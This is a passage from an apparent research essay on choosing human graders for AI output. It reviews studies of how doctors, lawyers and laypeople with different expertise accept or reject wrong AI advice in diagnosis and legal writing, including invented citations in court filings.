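|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% | 73% | 0.1% |
| Mostly shared mistakes | 10% | 94% | 8.5% |

Choosing a panel by how often its members agree would favor the one whose unanimous verdicts are far less reliable. In *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman similarly argues that researchers who don't mind sloppy data have peers who don't mind it either, so peer review shows only that a paper meets the standards of its subfield. A small preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress found that BMJ's review process dealt well with errors in the studies themselves but was much worse at detecting errors in the beliefs behind them, which suggests that shared beliefs are hard to question.

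A comparison can miss a blind spot specific to experts if the people who set the correct answers share it. If the paediatricians who set the answers learned the same outdated rule as the paediatricians who grade, the graders' mistakes will count as correct, and a parent who has just read the new guideline will be marked wrong. At least one person setting the answers should have a different background, such as helping to write the guidelines, and every verdict should cite a current source.

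### Who takes part, and how many

Experts who volunteer may be better at finding errors than those who don't. Only 48% of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues considered for their trial took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.1 against 2.7). Volunteers for a study of AI may also be unusually keen on AI or eager to expose its faults. Inviting everyone in a hospital department and paying them properly would reduce the problem, and reporting how many refused would make it easier to judge.

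Experience is also hard to separate from age. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Quality Reviewing Declines with Experience* describes a study in which most reviewers' work got worse over the years, and suggests cognitive decline and competing duties as possible reasons. Neither would mean that knowledge itself makes reviewers worse. Older experts may also have used chatbots less. Researchers should record age, workload and use of AI separately from expertise. They should ask about attitudes to AI only after the grading, so that the questions don't reveal where the answers came from.

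Small groups also make it hard to tell whether experts and non-experts differ. Suppose 20 parents and 20 paediatricians each judge five wrong answers in plain wording and five in clinical wording, and the results match the first table. With clinical wording, false acceptances rise by 18 points among paediatricians, with a margin of error of about 12, and by 4 points among parents, with a margin of 14. Only the paediatricians' rise is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the wording affects the two groups differently, because the difference between the rises is 14 points with a margin of 18.

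A comparison that finds no significant difference between experts and non-experts hasn't shown that they are the same. Boudreau makes the same point about the study by Godlee and colleagues, which found that hiding authors' names had no significant effect on the number of errors reviewers reported. Each group had only a few dozen reviewers, so there may have been no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

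Each group would have to give about 340 verdicts on wrong answers in each wording for an 80% chance of detecting a true 14-point difference. That could mean 34 graders per group, each judging ten wrong answers in each wording, though in practice it would take somewhat more because verdicts by the same person or on the same answer tend to be alike. Suppose the researcher wants to show that expertise makes no important difference, and decides in advance that anything under five points is unimportant. The whole margin of error would then have to fit within five points of zero, which would require more than 1,000 verdicts from each group in each wording.

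## Medicine: experience and wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have run many experiments on how people with different amounts of experience respond to wrong AI advice. Most of these experiments ask doctors for a diagnosis rather than a verdict on the AI's answer, so the main danger is automation bias. But a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion hasn't necessarily been misled by it, because she might have made the same mistake on her own.

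### Wrong suggestions about images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

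| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but the very experienced radiologists were still right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They also did at least as well as the other groups when the suggestion was right, which suggests that they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and not just more distrustful. If we assume that every wrong category came from the AI, *d′* is about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. These are minimum values, because some radiologists may have rejected the AI's category and then picked another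 wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists also leaned more towards the AI's category when it was too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. Five people are too few to measure the advantage precisely. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate in the experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate how often a wrong suggestion misleads radiologists in practice. Radiologists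 who see a wrong suggestion in nearly a third of cases have more reason for suspicion than they would in a hospital, so rarer errors might mislead a larger share of them.

Doctors can also recognise bad advice and follow it anyway. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in them. Each person received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. On the researchers' quality scale, radiologists rated inaccurate advice 1.0 point lower than accurate advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 lower. Yet accurate advice, compared with inaccurate advice, improved both groups' final diagnoses by about the same amount (40% for radiologists and 38% for the others).

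Bad advice lowered accuracy by about as much for radiologists as for the other physicians, but radiologists started from a higher level and still got more of those cases right. Among radiologists, 28% gave the right diagnosis in both of the cases with bad advice and 28% in neither. Among the other physicians, 17% were right in both and 42% in neither. These figures work out to about half of those cases right for radiologists and 38% for the others.

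All the advice in this experiment came from human experts, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when told it came from an AI. The label didn't significantly affect either group's diagnoses, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. For choosing graders, the ratings matter more than the diagnoses because graders rate answers.

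Results were similar for skin images. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 people, most of them dermatologists, to diagnose skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's probabilities for seven possible diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. In a further test with 155 of these people, the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. A median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and every experience group was vulnerable.

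The least experienced people changed their diagnosis 26% of the time and experts 15%. Those rates combine good and bad advice, so on their own they don't show whether experts were better at rejecting bad advice. The researchers also estimated confidence from how quickly people answered. When the AI disagreed with them, experts switched about 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% if they weren't, though both estimates have wide margins of error. The least experienced people tended to switch even when confident. Confident experts were usually right, which is more encouraging than Han and Dunning's quizzes, where experts were at least as sure of their wrong answers as non-experts were. Answer speed may be a better sign of what experts know than their own confidence ratings.

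### Two studies that measured doctors' own answers first

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, recorded people's diagnoses without advice as well as with it, which the mammogram and chest X-ray experiments did not. They showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden 21 photographs of children's eardrums, then showed the same photographs again with diagnoses from an invented AI, which was wrong about three of them. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

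| Clinical experience | AI right: alone, with AI | AI wrong: alone, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69%, 83% | 35%, 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64%, 81% | 40%, 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67%, 83% | 42%, 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71%, 87% | 56%, 36% |

The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' did, although the researchers write that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". That claim seems to rest on a misleading ratio: the number of times people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, whether the AI's or another, divided by the number of times they kept their right answer. The researchers treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The ratio was 1.2 across all participants (174 to 148) and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, who therefore still gave up nine right answers for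 every ten they kept.

Experience did help doctors tell good advice from bad a little better. The students' ratio of 1.4 means they gave up about 58% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, compared with about 47% for the most experienced doctors. When the AI was right, the students corrected about 48% of their wrong answers and the most experienced doctors about 60%. The experienced doctors still lost as many points as the students because they had started with more right answers.

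This advantage could be due to chance, since it rests on only three photographs and 34 highly experienced doctors. The photographs were also hard for everyone. "Experience" here means years of clinical work, and a doctor can spend eleven years in general practice without anyone checking how accurately she reads eardrums.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested an AI that really was inaccurate. It classified X-rays of hands, wrists and arms as normal or abnormal, and was correct on only 12 of 21 examinations. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each assessed three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the image areas the AI had relied on, and finally with its classification. On the examinations the AI got wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from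 68.6% to 64.3%. On those it got right, both groups' accuracy rose by similar amounts (13 and 15 points).

This again looks like modest protection. Students said the AI's verdict had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. But the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, and the final figures for wrong verdicts come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. The participants, many of them on their phones, also judged single images at first and whole examinations at the end, so part of any change may come from seeing more of the patient.

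An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the study had a baseline without AI, it gives fairly direct evidence that an AI's omissions can make specialists perform worse. All the readers were professionals, so the study can't show whether novices would have been affected more. For a grader, the nearest equivalent is an answer that omits a danger, such as the invented reply that didn't mention the baby's age.

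### Written cases

The strongest evidence that training protects people comes from written cases. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast radiology rotation. ChatGPT wrote the cases, each with a description of the patient and the scan, an AI estimate of cancer risk, and a sentence interpreting the estimate.

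Every case came in two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one version. This design is better than comparing easy cases with hard ones because the same patients appear with both right and wrong advice. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

| Residents | Decision | Correct with a right estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
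|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Advanced | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |

The advanced residents' ratings show that they noticed whether the AI was right, although they hardly seemed to. Residents rated their confidence in the AI's estimate on a scale from 1 to 5. The advanced residents gave right estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while the early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. This is close to a pure grading task, and the advanced residents were much better at it. They also trusted the right estimates more than the beginners did, so general suspicion can't explain the result.

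For cancers that the AI underestimated, the early-stage residents' recommendations were right 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the AI's estimate was right. The advanced residents' recommendations were right 96% of the time when the AI underestimated the cancer and 88% when its estimate was right. Each percentage comes from only 25 decisions, so the advanced residents' apparent improvement under wrong advice is probably due to chance.

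One likely reason the advanced residents did so much better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment is that the residents read a description of the scan and didn't have to interpret the scan itself. A resident who reads that a lump has irregular edges can reject a low risk estimate if she knows what irregular edges mean. The wrong estimates were also off by between 33 and 80 percentage points, and experts are generally good at rejecting large errors.

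The result should still encourage anyone hiring graders for written medical answers, because a wrong answer often includes facts that contradict it. But each group had only ten residents, and no one judged the cases without an AI estimate. Early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers even when the estimate was right, so part of their difficulty was lack of knowledge. The cases also had no biopsy results to settle the answer. Instead, two radiologists who had planned the cases agreed on the correct decisions. If they had taught any of the advanced residents, those residents could have scored well partly because they shared their teachers' habits.

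### Advice from language models

A language model gives reasons for its suggestions, which a doctor may find more persuasive than a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice. Even so, those who received wrong advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no errors.

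That 12-point gap understates how much worse the second group did on the cases with errors, because half of its advice was sound. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they scored only about 62% on the three with errors. Their choice of the most likely diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% in the group with error-free advice, which on the same assumption also implies about 62% for the cases with errors.

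The trial had no group without advice. It also had no novices, so it can't show whether medical knowledge protected the doctors. It can't show whether the course helped either, because everyone had taken it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* was a follow-up with 72 AI-trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors first learned how accurate the model was on standard tests. They then saw a percentage and a traffic light next to each piece of advice, based on how three other language models had rated it. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, though the margin of error is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9. Pointing doctors to the doubtful answers helped, which suggests that some of them had the knowledge to catch the errors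 but hadn't used it. But they may simply have trusted the traffic light, in which case a wrong light could have misled them too.

The way a model presents its reasons also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published patient cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format. The first format was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of possibilities doctors use in their own work, with a short justification for each of five diagnoses. The third was a chain of thought, which reasoned step by step towards one diagnosis.

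| Format | Gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Followed a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Differential diagnosis | 2.5 points | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Chain of thought | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the differential diagnosis, "followed" means that the radiologist chose the first item on the list.)

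Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as the other radiologists, and followed right ones slightly less often. They were therefore worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, and a stricter threshold for accepting advice wouldn't have solved the problem. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems to cover every possibility, so radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses.

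The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because GPT-4 produced a separate answer for each format and made different mistakes. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format, five with the single diagnosis and four with the chain of thought. Some of those mistakes may also have been easier to believe than others. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of the chain of thought disappeared, but this restriction also removed many of the cases in which the advice could have made a difference.

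The pattern was broadly similar for radiologists with less than 12 years in the field and those with 12 or more, and for general radiologists and specialists working on cases from their own specialty. Specialists' accuracy rose 13 points with the chain of thought and about 4 points with the list, though the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the format still matters for specialists. These comparisons cover accuracy across all the cases, so they don't show whether longer experience made anyone less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

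### Readers with different training and the same answers

The most useful experiment for choosing graders would give laypeople and doctors the same written answers and compare their verdicts with an independent answer key. Each available study lacks part of this design. Denecke and Gabarron had something like an answer key but only lay readers. When those readers judged a wrong reply about chest pain, 27% thought the advice was accurate and another 31% were undecided. Cardiologists, who were not tested, would presumably have done better.

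*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared readers at three levels of training, but it had no independent answer key. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert read 70 physician answers and 70 chatbot answers to real questions about medicines. The table shows how many answers each reader thought contained a factual error.

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers | Physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
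| Beginner | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Advanced | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

The expert flagged seven more of the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, but also eight more of the physicians' answers. The expert may have found real mistakes in both sets or may just have been stricter, and we can't tell which without a separate check of each answer. The advanced evaluator found fewer errors in the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, so more training didn't consistently lead to more objections.

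All three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, and they agreed almost perfectly on this. They agreed much less about which answers contained errors, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A beginner might therefore be good enough for an employer who only needs to know which of two medical answers is better, at least when the difference in quality is this large. Finding errors is harder, and the disagreement means that at least two of the three evaluators made mistakes when they tried.

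### When doctors ignore good advice

A doctor who rejects everything an AI suggests can't be fooled by it, but she loses its help. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found something close to this among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. They rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw an AI's rating and could move the slider. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong about five of the lesions.

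The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from 63%. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have scored 79%. They corrected their answer in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

The dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers, but that is weak evidence of good judgment, because they gave up a right answer after wrong advice slightly more often than they gave up a wrong answer after right advice. Comparing their decisions with those in the eardrum study explains this pattern.

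| People and task | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists judging skin lesions | 10% | 14% |
| Primary care doctors and students judging eardrums | 51% | 54% |

Neither group was good at judging when to change their minds, and the dermatologists were much less willing to do so. The tasks and the invented AIs differed too much for this to be a fair test of specialists against generalists, but a stricter threshold for changing an answer would produce this pattern.

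Experience worked the same way within Küper's sample. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, which made them less likely to take good advice and more likely to resist bad advice. This effect through trust was tiny, about a tenth of a percentage point per year of experience in each direction, so twenty more years would change either figure by about two points. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained no more from the AI overall than those with five or fewer.

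The scoring somewhat exaggerates the dermatologists' stubbornness. Küper counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after learning that the AI had rated a lesion malignant still didn't count as having corrected herself. On average, though, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating, so the scoring can't explain most of their stubbornness.

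Something similar may have happened in the trial of 50 doctors who scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. According to Sánchez, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions. The trial didn't test either explanation.

This problem will grow as models improve, because a grader who rejects good answers out of distrust does more harm when most answers are good. Her long experience may also come from years when the machines in her field were less reliable.

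### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, to test whether experienced doctors learn to resist a bad AI once they see its results. In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience saw 60 imaginary patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

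The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the physicians' average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

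When physicians followed the labels, the results made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. To notice the error, a physician had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the useless drug at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. Because they left so few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, they saw little of the evidence that would have exposed both mistakes.

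In an earlier study by the same researchers, ordinary internet users made the same errors. This doesn't prove that physicians are equally gullible, because nobody tested the groups side by side and participants in the earlier study weren't told the labels came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues admit that it may be reasonable to defer to a system when you know nothing about the disease. That argument applies better to the physicians' first few decisions than to their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 patients.

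The physicians in this experiment couldn't use what they knew about real diseases, and the rest of their training didn't stop them from believing the AI. Medical knowledge seems to protect people by giving them specific facts that contradict a wrong answer, not by making them more skeptical of AI advice in general. A grader at the edge of her competence is in a similar position, although she would have some relevant knowledge.

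Regular work with an AI might even weaken the skills experts need to check it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their hospitals introduced an AI assistant, and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. Differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, since nobody assigned the AI at random. Until someone repeats the study, an employer whose graders use AI all day has reason to test them occasionally without it.

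### Better judgment, more distrust, or a new weakness

Experience protects graders if it helps them reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. The clearest evidence that it does comes from the written breast-imaging cases. The mammogram experiment also found this, but its most experienced group was very small. More experienced participants also did better in the eardrum and radiography studies, though the difference could be due to chance. In the chest X-ray experiment, specialists were better at rating advice than at resisting it, so the diagnoses in the other experiments may underestimate how well specialists would do as graders.

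In Küper's study, by contrast, more experienced dermatologists were slightly more distrustful of all advice. Experts in the skin cancer study changed their diagnoses less often, which could reflect distrust, better judgment or both. The ChatGPT trials tested only doctors, so they don't measure what experience adds.

None of these studies found a cue that misleads specialists more than other people, but they weren't designed to find one. They mostly varied whether the advice was right, not its wording. The best candidate is the ranked list of diagnoses, which misled radiologists badly and follows a format that doctors learn to associate with careful thinking. Suppose an answer about a feverish baby ranks five possible causes, with a harmless virus first and meningitis last. A paediatrician might take the list as proof that the writer had considered the serious causes and ruled them out. A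 parent, who hasn't learned that association, might notice only the word "meningitis" and go to hospital.

Spitzer and colleagues' design could test this if the researchers wrote the wrong diagnoses themselves, so that each could appear both as a single line and at the top of a ranked list, and showed them to parents as well as paediatricians. If the list raised false acceptances much more among paediatricians than among parents, that would be the first good evidence in medicine of a cue that misleads experts more than non-experts.

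## Law: legal training, citations and plausible argument

A paediatrician can often reject a wrong answer because it contradicts something she knows. Lawyers rely less on memory because legal answers depend on statutes and court decisions, called authorities, which a careful lawyer looks up even in her own field. Legal training could therefore protect a grader by helping her recognise a bad argument, by leading her to check its sources, or both.

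### Five ways for a legal answer to be wrong

Suppose a tenant in England paid a £900 deposit on 1 March and moved in on 16 March, and the landlord registered the deposit with a protection scheme on 10 April. The Housing Act 2004 gives landlords 30 days from receiving a deposit to protect it. This landlord was late, so if the tenant sues, the court must award between one and three times the deposit. The table lists five invented wrong answers and, in the last three columns, reasoned guesses about what three readers could do about each.

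| Error | Example | Layperson | General lawyer | Housing specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | Cites a Court of Appeal case that doesn't exist | Can search for the name | Can search, and knows where | May wonder why she has never heard of it |
| Real authority misdescribed | Says the 2004 Act lets the court waive the award if the delay was innocent | Can find the Act but may misread it | Can read the section and see the word "must" | Knows the rule |
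| Wrong jurisdiction | Applies Scotland's limit of 30 working days | Has no reason for suspicion | Knows that Scottish law differs, but may not recognise the rule | Knows the English limit |
| Outdated law | Relies on a 2010 decision that let landlords escape by protecting the deposit before the hearing | Finds a real case that supports the answer | Finds the problem if she checks for later changes | Knows that Parliament changed the rule |
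| Bad reasoning | States the 30-day rule correctly but counts from 16 March | Can catch it by rereading | Can catch it | Can catch it, but may skim a rule she knows |

Anyone can check for an invented case in a few minutes. The 2010 decision is more dangerous because the answer describes it accurately, so looking it up would reassure a layperson. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a misdescribed case will also pass a citation search, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

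Searching for citations would miss many of the errors language models make. *LegalScope* (2026), which tested models on Chinese exam questions and real cases, found fluent answers with plausible rules that stated a rule too broadly, left out a condition or relied on facts that weren't in the question. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts commented on 104 AI answers and criticised 33 of them for applying the law weakly to the facts. Giving the models the right statutes halved the share of answers with comments about missing or incorrect statutes, from 34% to 17%. The share criticised for weak application hardly changed (31% and 28%).

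Legal training seems to help people see which facts matter. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about a real dispute for two minutes, then described it from memory in a request for legal advice. The law students included 87% of the key details and the others 68%. Someone who knows which facts are crucial should be more likely to notice when an answer ignores one, but the groups were tiny and the task wasn't grading.

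Law also has questions with more than one defensible answer. German examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing. A lawyer who rejects such an answer because she prefers another reading of the statute has made a false rejection, but a study with a single reference answer would count her as correct.

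### Laypeople comparing lawyers with ChatGPT

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked UK residents how confident they would feel acting on short pieces of advice about traffic, planning and property law. Each person read 18 cases, nine with advice from a lawyer and nine with advice from ChatGPT. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
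|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, not told the source (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, told the source (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, not told the source (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice in both experiments. Among those who did know, the difference was not statistically significant, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher than the first group did. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to guess whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written each piece, and did only a little better than chance (area under the ROC curve of 0.59).

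These results show which advice people preferred, not how often they accepted wrong advice, because the researchers didn't assess whether the advice was correct. In one of the published examples, a person asked about a council that had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT accepted that the council could do this, cited two sections of a planning act and advised the person to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that restrictions on material or colour apply only in special cases, such as a conservation area. Both answers cite legislation, and a layperson couldn't tell from ChatGPT's answer that it had failed to address whether the fence needed permission at all.

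The lawyers' answers were longer than ChatGPT's (170 words on average, against 124), so length can't explain the preference. ChatGPT's language was more complex, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. But the lawyers also hedged more, and each field had only one lawyer, so personal style could have contributed. No lawyers rated the advice, so the study doesn't show whether they would also have preferred ChatGPT's.

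### Lawyers grading legal work

Lawyers who grade the same work often disagree. Nagl describes a German study in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice exams using a model solution. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, one professor's grades agreed only moderately with the others' (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *BenGER* (2026), blind reviewers agreed about as closely (0.63) when grading German case solutions, a third of which were written by AI models. These figures cover overall quality, so they don't show how often lawyers disagree about whether a statement of law is correct.

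Lawyers may rate an answer higher simply for using legal vocabulary. Nagl cites a 1972 study by Linn, Klein and Hart in which law school essays with more legal jargon got higher grades. This doesn't prove that the jargon raised the grades, because students who know more law probably use more legal terms.

In one small test, expert graders seem not to have been swayed by good style. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how models took a Polish exam for the board that hears appeals about public contracts, and wrote three judgments. The official examining committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An AI grader with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. The two gave similar scores for style and language but disagreed sharply about the law. The comparison suggests what expertise adds over a poor automated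 grader, but not over a layperson.

How lawyers record their judgment also matters. JudgmentBench, another study that Nagl describes, had practising attorneys judge AI answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored answers against a list of criteria. The higher correlation may not mean that pairwise comparison helps attorneys catch legal errors. The researchers produced the quality levels by instructing a model to write better or worse, which changed everything about the answers together, so an attorney could have picked the better answer by its polish without finding any legal errors.

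Legal graders may agree largely because they have an answer key. In *LegalScope*, two practising lawyers scored answers without knowing which model had written them. Their scores matched an AI grader's closely on exam questions with reference answers (0.91) but only weakly on questions from real cases (0.31). The lawyers may have seen problems that the AI grader missed, but this is a guess, since there were only ten real-case questions and no independent check.

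### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known evidence that lawyers accept wrong AI output comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" he wrote (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

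According to Castel's order, a lawyer with about thirty years' experience had done the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers then reported that they couldn't find several of those cases. When the court demanded copies, the two lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel found that parts of it looked like a real judgment, but he called the legal analysis in one of the opinions "gibberish".

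The colleague who signed never looked at the opinions, so he wasn't fooled by how convincing they were. He took the sources on trust, like the researchers who didn't check citations in their own field. The first lawyer came closer to a false acceptance, since he had the invented text and still filed it, though he may not have read it closely. The airline's lawyers had similar training and found the problem by looking for the cases.

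Checking that a case exists isn't enough either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware in November 2026, in which a lawyer's brief attributed fake quotations to real cases. After learning this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, so he probably knew the risk.

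Judges can miss invented cases too, and their work is closer to grading because they decide whether arguments are sound. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports that a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in which a judge had sided with someone who seemingly relied on AI-generated citations. Judges sometimes sign orders that one side has drafted, so this judge too may not have checked the citations.

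The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, but part of the fall may be because some cases are added to the database late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held in late December 2025, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

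The type of error may be changing. In February 2026 a US federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database in early May 2026 loosely fit this. Of the 28 involving people representing themselves, 25 included an invented case or other invented material, compared with 13 of the 18 involving lawyers. Four of the lawyers' entries listed only false quotations. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it would also be expected if lawyers more often check that a case exists without reading it.

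### Why the court cases can't give an error rate

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that this doesn't establish who makes more errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group filed.

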